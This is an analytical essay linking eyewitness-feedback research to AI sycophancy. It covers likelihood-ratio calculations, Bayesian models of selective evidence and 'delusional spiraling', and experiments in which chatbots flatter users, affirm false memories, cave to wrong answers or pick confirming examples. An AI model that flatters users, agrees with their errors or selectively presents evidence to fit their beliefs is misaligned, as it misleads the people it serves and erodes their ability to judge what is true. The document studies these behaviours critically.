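
Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022) did not find a reliable difference in a more recent experiment, reported in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*. They showed 128 students a video of a man at an airport switching his bag with another passenger's. The experimenter said the man's bag held a bomb, showed the students a lineup with or without him in it, and told half of them, "Good job! You got the guy." Mistaken witnesses' retrospective certainty averaged 51% without feedback and 66% with it. For accurate witnesses, the averages were 75% and 84%.

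The rise was therefore about 7 points larger among the mistaken witnesses, but this estimate is very imprecise because each group had only about 32 people. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a rise 7 points larger among accurate witnesses to one 21 points larger among mistaken witnesses. The gap between the two groups hardly changed relative to the spread within them (1.15 standard deviations without feedback and 1.00 with it). Taken alone, these ratings look more like inflation than a loss of discrimination. The meta-analysis includes far more witnesses, so mistaken witnesses probably still gain more confidence in most cases, but the size of the difference seems to vary a good deal.

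All these experimenters gave the same message to accurate and mistaken witnesses. This also happens to the witnesses who matter most in court, because everyone who picks the suspect can be told that she did, whether he is guilty or innocent. In *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses*, a British study of 134 witnesses to real crimes, those who had picked the suspect answered several questions differently from those who had picked a filler, before either group learned whom they had picked. So real witnesses' reports contain information that feedback could destroy. The study can't show whether feedback did destroy it, because nobody knew which suspects were guilty.

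### Why mistaken witnesses may gain more

The usual explanation assumes that witnesses work out how certain they were from whatever clues they have. A witness who picks the real culprit has a good clue in how closely the photograph matches the face in her memory, which psychologists call ecphoric similarity. A witness who picks an innocent man has only a weak match, so she relies more on the officer's remark when asked how certain she was.

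The explanation also applies to questions that are not about certainty. Bhaskara notes that the accurate witnesses in the 2002 experiment gave higher ratings on other questions too. They may have judged how well they had seen the man by how easily they recognised him.

If this is right, accurate witnesses should lose their protection against feedback as their memory fades. An experiment by Quinlivan and colleagues (2012) found that feedback also influenced accurate witnesses when a week passed before they answered the questions. Accurate witnesses in real cases, who often testify months later, may therefore be less resistant to feedback than the 2002 results suggest. This is bad for calibration, but its effect on discrimination is harder to predict. After a long delay, feedback might raise the confidence of accurate and inaccurate witnesses more equally, but the difference in memory between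 them would also have shrunk.

A simpler explanation for at least some of the difference is that accurate witnesses start with higher confidence, so theirs can't rise as far. In Lebensfeld and Smalarz's experiment, accurate witnesses who received no feedback averaged 75% confidence, which left room to rise 25 points, while mistaken witnesses averaged 51%, which left 49. Even someone who weighed new evidence perfectly would gain less confidence if she were already nearly sure. Evidence strong enough to raise one person's confidence from 50% to 75% should raise another's from 90% to only about 96%. The second person would still be more confident, so a listener could rank the two correctly if they reported their confidence precisely enough, but not if both rounded up to "certain".

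The result after a week's delay doesn't settle which explanation is better. Fading memory weakens a witness's own clues, but it probably also lowers her certainty, which leaves it more room to rise. Both explanations may be true, and either process can make confidence less informative.

### What people watching the testimony can tell

People give eyewitnesses a lot of weight. Smalarz describes a 1974 experiment in which adding one eyewitness to a circumstantial case raised guilty verdicts from 18% to 72%. When the defence proved that the witness had very poor eyesight and had not been wearing his glasses, 68% still voted to convict. Two later studies found that confirming feedback makes people more likely to believe mistaken witnesses. Researchers had to show people both mistaken and accurate witnesses to find out whether feedback also makes the two harder to tell apart.

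Smalarz and Wells (2014) ran a two-stage experiment in *Post-identification feedback to eyewitnesses impairs evaluators' abilities to discriminate*. Witnesses to a simulated crime saw a lineup with or without the culprit, and some then received confirming feedback. Each witness testified on video to an interviewer who did not know whether the witness was right or had received feedback. Other participants, the evaluators, then watched the videos and judged whether each identification was accurate.

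When witnesses received no feedback, evaluators believed 70% of the accurate ones and 36% of the mistaken ones. With feedback, they believed about 63% of each. Assuming equal numbers of accurate and mistaken witnesses, evaluators judged 67% correctly without feedback and 50%, which is chance level, with it.

Feedback also made evaluators too trusting on average. Half the witnesses in each group were right, and evaluators believed about 53% of those who had received no feedback and 63% of those who had. Being more sceptical of everyone could have corrected this overbelief, but it wouldn't have helped evaluators tell which witnesses were right.

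Lebensfeld and Smalarz repeated the experiment with many of the same materials and 128 new evaluators. Each watched four witnesses, one of each type, without knowing how many were accurate. Half of the evaluators also saw the witnesses cross-examined, which made no reliable difference.

| Experiment | Feedback | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smalarz and Wells | None | 70% | 36% |
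| Smalarz and Wells | Confirming | About 63% | About 63% |
| Lebensfeld and Smalarz | None | 70% | 33% |
| Lebensfeld and Smalarz | Confirming | 68% | 57% |

Evaluators lost slightly less of their ability to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones this time. The remaining 11-point gap in belief could be due to chance, but evaluators also rated the testimony on other scales, such as how convincing the witness was and how good a view she had. On the average of these ratings, accurate witnesses still scored reliably higher after feedback, by 0.39 standard deviations compared with 1.14 without it.

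In both experiments, feedback did not reliably raise mistaken witnesses' self-ratings more than accurate witnesses', but it made the mistaken witnesses much more believable to evaluators. Smalarz and Wells suggest that feedback changes how witnesses behave in ways that a rating scale doesn't capture. Smalarz gives the example of two witnesses who both answer "Pretty certain", one at once and the other with a questioning tone. Their answers would look the same in a transcript, but someone watching would notice the difference. If they are right, an experimenter who records only witnesses' ratings can miss some of the harm that feedback does.

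Smalarz's later experiment, funded by a grant from the US Department of Justice, did not find the damage. It used the airport film, 240 witnesses and 162 evaluators. She told some witnesses, "Good job! You identified the suspect." In the group meant to repeat the original procedure, feedback had no reliable effect even on average belief (61% without feedback, 55% with it).

The other witnesses had answered questions on video before any feedback. In these groups, feedback raised the share of witnesses whom evaluators believed from 44% to 60.5%. Evaluators were still more likely to believe accurate witnesses than mistaken ones, and feedback did not measurably reduce this difference. Smalarz suspects that the early questions protected evaluators' ability to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, but she could not test this because that ability had not fallen in the group without early questions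 either.

One of her two explanations for the failed replication is that witnesses in the 2014 experiment rated their certainty on a computer straight after the feedback, which may have fixed the inflated judgement in their minds before the interview. In her own experiment, witnesses in the comparison group went straight to the interview. She doubts this explanation because Wells and colleagues found that delaying the questions did not weaken the effect.

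The other explanation is that her interviews were longer. The interviewer asked how many people were standing in the check-in line, whether any of them noticed the switch and what the bag looked like. These questions may have made witnesses return to their actual memories, and the answers may have given evaluators something to judge besides confidence. This explanation seems more plausible, because feedback can inflate witnesses' accounts of how well they saw without supplying details such as the number of people in line. However, no one has tested it by varying only the length of the interview.

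The three experiments are also not fully independent, because Smalarz worked on all of them. The two later ones had only about 30 witnesses of each type, and their main analyses accounted for differences among evaluators but not among the witnesses in the videos, so a few unusually convincing witnesses could have had a large effect. Confirming feedback can clearly make testimony much less informative, but the evidence doesn't show how often it does.

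A juror who knows that a witness received confirming feedback could discount the witness's confidence, but may see no reason to, because people don't seem to expect feedback to raise it. In an experiment with 98 participants, Hasel (2006), in *Do people discount testimony by eyewitnesses who received testimony-bolstering feedback?*, told some of them that a witness had received confirming feedback. They predicted much the same answers from the witness as participants who had not been told.

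### Damage to the memory itself

Feedback can also make a witness less accurate the next time she sees a lineup. The same two psychologists showed this in a separate 2014 experiment with 145 witnesses who had all picked someone from a lineup without the culprit. The experimenter told some of them that they had identified the suspect, then pretended to have shown them the wrong photographs by accident. He asked them to disregard the first lineup and showed them a second one that included the culprit.

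Witnesses were worse at recognising the culprit if they had received confirming feedback on their mistake, or if their first lineup contained people who did not look much like him. The two effects were independent. Perhaps a witness who hears that she was right accepts the face in the photograph as the one she saw, and it starts to replace the original in her memory. This poorer recognition is a separate harm from the loss of discrimination. An investigator who wrote down the witness's confidence before the feedback would still have a good record of her first choice, but that would not restore her memory of the culprit.

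Correcting witnesses instead of praising them can also harm their later performance. *Eyewitness identifications of multiple culprits* (Palmer, Brewer and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, with 557 participants in total, in which people saw a simulated crime with two culprits. Hearing that they had got the first lineup wrong could make them worse at the second, which was for the other culprit.

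### What a study of AI would have to find

A rise in users' average confidence after an assistant agrees with them would not show that their confidence had become less informative about whether they were right. A study would need three further results to show the same damage as in the eyewitness experiments.

1. Users' initial confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If it does not, the assistant's agreement has no information to destroy.

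2. After the assistant agrees, users' current confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than it does among similar users who receive a neutral reply. Researchers would have to compare the groups across the whole confidence scale, since an equal rise for everyone can also produce many more highly confident errors. They would also need enough right and wrong answers with which the assistant agreed.

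3. Other people become worse at telling which users are right. The man with the home office told his wife that there was no doubt about the deduction. A study would need to put people in her position, let them hear users who had and had not received the assistant's agreement, and ask them whom they believed. It should also vary whether they hear the user's reasons, because Smalarz's longer interviews may have protected her evaluators by giving them more than confidence to judge.

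## How much an assistant's agreement is worth as evidence

In the eyewitness experiments, "Good, you identified the suspect" was worthless as evidence because the experimenters said it whether or not the witness was right. An AI assistant's agreement is usually some evidence that the user is right. A chatbot has information about tax rules, for example, so it is probably somewhat more likely to agree with someone who has the rules right than with someone who has them wrong. Such truth-dependent feedback should make people more confident, but how much more depends on how often the assistant also agrees with people who are wrong.

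### What an agreeable reply contains

Suppose the chatbot tells the man with the home office that he is right and that he has asked a sharp question. It adds that people can deduct the cost of a room they use only for work, and gives the example of a self-employed designer who deducts part of her rent. Like the officer's remark to the witness, this reply contains a verdict and praise, but it also contains a fact and an example. Both can be true and still mislead him if he is an employee and the rules for employees are different.

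Praise and agreement can vary separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied models' replies to users who proposed right or wrong answers to simple sums and factual questions. By adjusting a model's internal activity, the researchers could make it flatter users more while hardly changing how often it accepted their wrong answers, or accept more wrong answers while hardly changing how much it flattered them. An assistant that has stopped flattering people may therefore agree with their mistakes as often as before.

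Praise on its own seems to be very weak evidence. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to comment on arguments, mathematical work and poems, without instructing it to be more or less agreeable. Among the comparisons that showed any difference, the comments became more positive in 94.7% when the user said "I really like" the piece, and in only 2.2% when the user said "I really dislike" it. The work was the same each time, so a user who says he likes his own poem learns little from the assistant's praise.

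Users may still mistake praise for an evaluation. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise is about what the user produced rather than about the user. In extreme cases, such praise can dominate a conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of chatbot messages in its participants' logs attributed grand significance to the user, for example by describing an idea as worth billions of dollars.

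### Calculating the value of a verdict

The value of a verdict depends on two rates, the share of right users the assistant agrees with and the share of wrong users it agrees with. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of agreement. To update a belief, multiply the odds of being right by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × (agreement with right users / agreement with wrong users)

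Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant agrees with 95% of users who are right and 80% of users who are wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. A user who is 60% sure has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Agreement raises those odds to about 1.78, a probability of 64%. The user has learned almost nothing, because the assistant would probably have agreed even if the user were wrong.

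Now suppose he believes that the assistant agrees with only 10% of wrong users. He then uses a ratio of 9.5, which raises his odds to 14.25 and his confidence to 93%. His arithmetic is correct, but he underestimates how often the assistant agrees with wrong users. Among people like him who are told they are right, everyone is 93% sure, but only 64% are right.

Disagreement from the same assistant would be rarer but much stronger evidence. The assistant disagrees with 5% of users who are right and 20% of users who are wrong, a ratio of 0.25, so his confidence should fall 33 points, from 60% to 27%. He should expect disagreement 11% of the time. The other 89% of the time the assistant will agree, and his confidence should rise by only 4 points.

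Overestimating how strongly an assistant's agreement supports an answer makes users' confidence less well calibrated. It can also make confidence less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones if people who know less about a subject trust the assistant more, since they then gain the most confidence.

### Agreement on questions with a right answer

Few tests report both of the rates this calculation needs, but *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. Liu, Li and colleagues asked three Chinese models 12,165 yes/no questions from real Chinese web searches. They asked each question in three versions: without an opinion, from a user who thought the answer was yes, and from a user who thought it was no. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". Each was tested with and without reasoning, a setting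 in which the model works through a problem before answering.

| Model | Agrees with right users | Agrees with wrong users | Likelihood ratio | Ratio if the user gives no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no reasoning | 57.0% | 26.8% | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 71.0% | 41.4% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | 48.1% | 22.1% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 63.9% | 26.9% | 2.4 | 2.8 |
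| Doubao, no reasoning | 52.7% | 21.6% | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Doubao, reasoning | 73.1% | 31.1% | 2.4 | 3.0 |

With these ratios, agreement should raise a user's confidence from 60% to between 72% and 79%. Disagreement was again more informative. Qwen with reasoning contradicted 25.7% of users who were right and 56.1% of those who were wrong, so a contradiction from it should lower a user's confidence from 60% to about 41%.

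The last column gives the ratio for a user who keeps his opinion to himself and checks whether the model's answer matches it. This ratio is higher in all six cases. When users gave their opinion, the models agreed with wrong users more often in every case, and this outweighed any increase in agreement with right users.

These ratios may not apply to other assistants or to ordinary use. The models answered from memory in one word, and even the best got only 63% of the questions right when given no opinion. A more accurate assistant that could search the web would probably give more informative verdicts. But Liu and colleagues gave the models a right and a wrong opinion on every question, whereas real users make most of their mistakes on confusing questions. If models tend to get those same questions wrong, their agreement is worth less than the table suggests.

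User suggestions also influenced earlier OpenAI models. Arvin (2025) gave five of them 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions in *Check My Work?*. Accuracy rose by up to 15 points when the user mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the user mentioned a wrong one. The effects were largest in the smallest models.

Users can also argue with an answer. Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly challenge GPT-5.4-mini's answers to factual questions. The default assistant ended with the right answer 59.6% of the time, and the same model told to put accuracy before agreement did so 81.9% of the time. The two versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test in which no user gave an opinion, so the difference came from how they responded to pressure.

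When a model gives in to a user, it may be correcting a mistake or abandoning a right answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the two using arithmetic problems. When a user said he was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, by 51 percentage points, and often redid the calculation first. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. A user who persuades Sonnet to change its answer therefore has some reason to think he is right, but one who persuades Haiku on such problems has none, even though both models would tell him much the same thing.

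Models also give in more easily when they are unsure. In another part of their study, which used 240 short moral stories, Huang and Zhang found that an opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's own answers to a story were divided than when it always gave the same answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also found that models yielded more often when their original answer had been wrong. Agreement may therefore be least reliable on hard questions, which are often the ones users most want to check.

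### Agreement on questions without a right answer

On matters of opinion, a high rate of agreement shows that an assistant tends to side with the user, but not how often the user is wrong. Naveed and Fain asked the default GPT-5.4-mini questions about philosophy, politics and language research, and included a user's view with each question. Each question had two possible answers, so an assistant that ignored the user's view would agree with it about 50% of the time. The default assistant agreed 71.7% to 79.9% of the time.

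They also gave it 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing the same personal conflict from opposite sides. In 24.6% of the pairs, it told both people they were not at fault. Some of these verdicts may be right, since sometimes neither side is at fault. But if an assistant would support either side, its support can't help someone work out which side is right.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, while the models averaged about 87%, based on the paper's charts. The models also endorsed 47% of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

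In these tests, the closest thing to a right answer is the community's vote on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. A vote doesn't prove that the poster was wrong, and Reddit users have their own norms, but the result held up when Cheng and colleagues used other people's judgments instead.

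Even if we accept the vote as correct, the 51% measures only how often the models agreed with users who were in the wrong, but it still limits how informative their agreement could be. If the models affirmed every user who was in the right, the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.51, or just under 2. Someone who is 60% sure that he behaved well should therefore move to no more than about 75% when a typical model in this test agrees with him.

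### Why training produces agreement

Developers train assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model to produce more of the kinds of reply that people rate highly. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree, whether or not those people are right. Users seem to have this preference. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, they rated sycophantic replies as better, and in Naveed and Fain's, they were less satisfied with the assistant that put accuracy first.

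Rewarding only correct agreement may not solve the problem. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* describes a 2026 experiment in which the training examples showed users giving the right greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirming it. Because the users were always right, the examples gave the model no reason to check their answers. The model learned to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones.

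Training can leave a model with relevant information that it doesn't include in its reply. Vennemeyer and colleagues looked only at questions that a model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. Early in processing, the model's internal activity was almost the same whether it was about to agree with a right answer or a wrong one. From the activity in the middle stages, the researchers could tell the two cases apart almost perfectly. The user sees only the agreement, which can be worded identically in both cases.

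### When the assistant chooses examples to fit the user's idea

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how an assistant can make people certain without saying whether they are right. Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to work out the rule behind them. She guesses "numbers that go up by two", and the assistant offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. If the real rule is "any even numbers", the example follows it. But the example also fits her guess, and such examples would be much more common if her guess were right, so she becomes surer of it.

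In their model, the user considers several hypotheses and gives each one a probability, p(h). She tells the assistant one of them, her guess g, and is more likely to name a hypothesis the more she believes it. The assistant then gives her an example d of the kind she would see if g were true. She takes it for an ordinary example from the world and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

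p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)

Here p(d | h) is the probability of the example if h is true, and p(d) is how likely she thought the example was before she saw it. To find the average belief across many such users, we weight each possible result by how often it happens. Σ(d) is the sum over all examples, and Σ(g) is the sum over all guesses.

1. average belief in h = Σ(d) Σ(g) p(h | d) × p(d | g) × p(g)
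2. = Σ(d) p(h | d) × [Σ(g) p(d | g) × p(g)]
3. = Σ(d) p(h | d) × p(d)
4. = Σ(d) p(d | h) × p(h)
5. = p(h)

In line 1, a user names g with probability p(g) and then sees d with probability p(d | g). Line 2 groups the terms that depend on the guess. The part in brackets is how likely the user thought the example was, so line 3 replaces it with p(d). Line 4 applies Bayes' rule, and p(d) cancels. The probabilities of all the examples under h add up to 1, which leaves the original belief, so on average the users have learned nothing.

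Each user still changes her mind. Suppose everyone starts by giving the truth a probability of 20% and a popular mistake 80%. Some examples favour the truth and others favour the mistake. The first kind makes up 80% of examples if the truth holds and 20% if the mistake does, and the second kind makes up the rest. After one example, the 32% of users who saw the first kind raise their belief in the truth to 50%, and the 68% who saw the second kind lower theirs to about 6%. The average belief in the truth is still 20%.

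As the examples accumulate, each user becomes certain of one hypothesis, but only about 20% of users are right. Examples drawn from the real world would have led nearly all of them to the truth. A researcher who measured only users' average belief in the truth would find that the assistant had no effect. But because all the users are equally certain, a listener can no longer use their confidence to tell who is right.

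The result depends on users not knowing that the assistant chooses examples to fit their guesses. A user who knew this would expect a fitting example whether or not her guess was true. The example would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so her confidence in the guess would not change.

For average belief to stay unchanged, users must also name each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If everyone in this case named the popular mistake because it seemed most likely, their average belief in the truth would fall from 20% to about 15% after one example and eventually to almost nothing. If the truth were the more popular idea, the same habit would raise that average. Batista and Griffiths also tested their prediction with 557 people.

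### "Delusional spiraling"

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model, intended to explain how some people become convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. The paper describes an accountant, Eugene Torres, who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and reports that a support group has documented almost 300 such cases.

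Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who starts out 50% sure of a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, and is more likely to state the one she believes more. The chatbot gets two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and its reply is usually either impartial or sycophantic. An impartial reply reports one of the two pieces at random. A sycophantic reply makes whatever claim will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent the evidence. The user then updates her belief. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100%, simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that the claim was false.

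A user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial gives each reply a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of the false claim once 12 more replies support it than oppose it. She almost never became that sure with an impartial chatbot. She did so significantly more often when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. That rate matches Batista and Griffiths's result, since this user started at 50%. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less harm.

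Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to present. If the claim is false, each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting it, so a chatbot with two pieces to choose from will find at least one that supports it 64% of the time. If the claim is true, it will find one 84% of the time. The supporting evidence it presents therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, but an unsuspecting user treats it as 1.5.

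Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who suspects sycophancy. She knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but has to infer from the conversation how often this one is sycophantic. She became certain of the false claim much less often than an unsuspecting user, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. The danger declined once the share reached about 60%, because she could easily notice such constant agreement and then gave the replies little weight. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to deal with because it is right often enough to be worth listening to.

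Suspicion helped less against the chatbot that told only selected truths. That chatbot was more dangerous to the suspicious user than the one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect. Suspicion doesn't always protect real users either. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but his delusions continued.

Chandra and colleagues argue that if even a perfectly rational user is vulnerable, we shouldn't be surprised when real people are. This reasonably explains how sycophancy can mislead people who reason well. But they go too far in treating their simulated user as an upper limit on how well people can resist it. The simulated user's only source of evidence is the chatbot, whereas the man with the home office can also look up the rule on the tax authority's website.

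## Experiments on tasks with a known right answer

Simulated users revise their beliefs as their designers specify. To learn whether real people become more confident without becoming more accurate, researchers have to ask them questions with known right answers. Experiments of this kind have used memories of a robbery, a number puzzle, faulty computer code and guesses about strangers' incomes. In all of them an AI responded to people's answers, but its responses varied widely, and agreement was often only part of them.

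### Affirming a witness's mistakes

An early experiment comes closest to the eyewitness research. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery in a shop. The participants then played Pac-Man for a few minutes before the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 50.

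One group had no interview. Another filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these five was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A third group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot that did not comment on their answers. The fourth group talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which commented on each answer. Chan and colleagues had instructed it to affirm correct answers and any answer that accepted a false detail. When one participant said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot replied that this was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and called the participant's attention to detail "commendable".

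After another short break, everyone answered new questions, such as whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car, on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Any answer above 4 to a question about one of the five false details counted as a false memory. Nearly all participants answered the same questions again a week later.

| Group | False memories out of 5, same day | Confidence score, same day | False memories out of 5, a week later | Confidence score, a week later |
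|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interview | 0.54 | 0.48 | 1.02 | 0.68 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 0.84 | 1.46 | 0.78 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 0.79 |
| Affirming chatbot | 1.82 | 1.02 | 1.84 | 1.12 |

On the day of the film, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as people who had no interview, and reliably more than either of the other groups. Their confidence score was about twice that of the group with no interview, but not reliably higher than that of the people who had filled in the survey. Most of the rise in confidence may therefore have come from the misleading questions, which raised it nearly as much on paper, without any agreement or praise.

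The scripted chatbot is the best comparison for judging the effect of affirmation, because it asked the same questions and the researchers had introduced both chatbots as police AIs. The affirming chatbot's group was more confident than the scripted chatbot's group on the first day, but the difference could have been due to chance (1.02 against 0.81). A week later the difference was larger and statistically reliable (1.12 against 0.79). The affirming chatbot's group also remained reliably more confident than the group with no interview, even though the no-interview group's false memories had nearly doubled by then. The one-week results are therefore better evidence that affirmation raised confidence than the first-day results.

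Even these results may not show that anyone became surer of a given false memory, because the confidence score also depends on how many people had false memories. Chan and colleagues calculated the score by subtracting 4 from the answer on the seven-point scale, so every false memory scored 1, 2 or 3. An average of 0.48 is possible only if many of the scores were zeros, presumably from people who had no false memories. The two groups' averages could therefore differ even if people with false memories were equally sure of them in both groups. If those people averaged 1.4, and there were 17 of them among the 50 with no interview and 36 among the 50 who talked to the affirming chatbot, the group averages would be 0.48 and 1.01, almost exactly the published figures.

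Confidence in true memories hardly differed, at 2.26 with the affirming chatbot and 2.28 with no interview. This resembles the 2002 finding by Bradfield, Wells and Olson that feedback raised confidence among mistaken witnesses but not reliably among accurate ones. The contrast between true and false memories fits the idea that affirmation makes confidence less informative, but it is weak evidence for it. In the 2002 experiment, accurate and mistaken witnesses answered the same question and received the same message. In the chatbot experiment, the false memories concerned the five details that the interview had misrepresented, while most of the true ones must have concerned other details. The score for true memories was also close to its maximum of 3, and the score for false memories could rise simply because more people had them.

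The chatbot also contradicted a participant who doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. It replied that this did not match its records and that the tattoo might have been hard to notice. There was no tattoo, but the participant later reported having seen one. Some of the false memories may therefore have come from contradiction rather than agreement.

Chan and colleagues measured people's current confidence and did not ask how sure they had been before the chatbot replied. The experiment therefore could not test whether people misremember having been certain all along, as eyewitnesses can. It does show that an interviewer who affirms people's errors can lead them to make more, which is closer to the damage to memory that Smalarz and Wells found than to a change in confidence alone.

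### Examples that fit a wrong guess

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction that examples chosen to suit a user's idea make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. They had 557 people play a game based on the puzzle about the numbers 2, 4, 6 with a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The real rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, the players guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. After each of the first two rounds, the chatbot showed them another sequence.

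The researchers varied how the chatbot chose these sequences. One version offered sequences that fit the player's guess. Another offered sequences that followed the real rule but not the guessed one, such as 2, 8, 14 for a player who guessed "numbers that go up by two". A third took its sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers. The default assistant had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

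| How the chatbot chose its examples | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default assistant | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Players with the default assistant did about as badly as players whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. Players who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the rule as those with the default assistant, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Examples chosen to contradict the player's guess helped far less. The difference in how often players found the rule with contradicting examples and with confirming ones could be due to chance.

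A fifth version of the chatbot had instructions to validate the player's thinking enthusiastically but none about choosing sequences. In that group 11.8% found the rule, twice the share with the default assistant. The groups were small and the difference may well be due to chance, but it gives no sign that warm praise did more harm than the default assistant's ordinary behaviour. Which numbers players saw had the largest effect on whether they found the rule.

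Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default assistant "suppressed" discovery and inflated confidence. The comparison with random examples shows that it was much less helpful than it could have been. But every group received further examples, so the experiment can't show whether the default assistant was worse than no assistant at all. Without a group that received none, the 5.4-point rise in confidence is also hard to interpret, because people might become slightly surer of a guess just by thinking about it for longer or stating it three times. Nearly all of the 62-point difference in confidence between the default assistant and random examples comes from people losing confidence when they saw random examples.

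That loss of confidence also differs from a change in a witness's confidence, because a player's earlier and later ratings may be about different answers. A witness who has picked the fourth man keeps that choice throughout, but these players could change their guess in every round. Someone who was 80% sure of "numbers that go up by two" might end up 20% sure of a completely different rule.

Players also dropped out at unequal rates. Of those who saw confirming examples, 1.8% failed to give a final rating, compared with 16.1% of those who saw random ones. The difference could distort the averages if, for example, those who left had stayed confident and become bored, but it can't explain the main result. Even if everyone who left the random group had finished with unchanged confidence, the average fall would still have been about 48 points.

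Among players who never found the rule, confidence rose by an average of 10.5 points when the chatbot confirmed their guesses and fell by 15.8 when it contradicted them. The players whose guesses were confirmed became more confident in wrong guesses, so their calibration got worse.

It is much less clear whether their discrimination got worse. Only about nine people found the rule with confirming examples, and about six with the default assistant, too few to compare with the people who didn't. The published averages imply that those nine gained almost no confidence while the mistaken players gained 10.5 points, as we would expect if agreement favours errors. But in the group given contradicting examples, the averages imply that people who found the rule lost more confidence than people who didn't. Examples that help people find the right answer may therefore leave them unsure of it, and a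 listener who trusted the most confident player in that group might well pick someone who was wrong.

### Leaving mistakes uncorrected

Number puzzles are artificial, and people who consult an assistant at work usually have a longer problem and several beliefs about it, some of them wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 students two machine-learning programs, one predicting people's incomes and the other the quality of wine. Each program contained four mistakes that made its predictions worse. The students, who had taken an introductory course or taught themselves the basics, had 10 to 15 minutes with a chatbot to improve each program.

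The students used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other, without knowing that the two differed. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's misconceptions, which another model had inferred from the conversation. The researchers told one chatbot to be sycophantic. They gave the other no instructions about sycophancy, and it corrected most mistakes. But the model that listed the misconceptions had access to the solutions, so the corrective chatbot had information that an ordinary default assistant wouldn't have.

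Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement to their programs with the corrective chatbot, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one. They asked the two chatbots similar numbers of questions that contained a misconception and followed their advice about equally often, but the sycophantic chatbot's advice more often led them in the wrong direction.

Before and after each task, the students also rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (sure it is false) to 100 (sure it is true). Bo and colleagues reversed the sign for false statements and averaged the ratings, so a positive rating always meant confidence in the truth. After adjusting for the students' initial ratings, the average was about 22 points lower with the sycophantic chatbot. The number of statements on which students leaned the right way did not differ reliably, so the main difference was in how strongly they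 held their beliefs.

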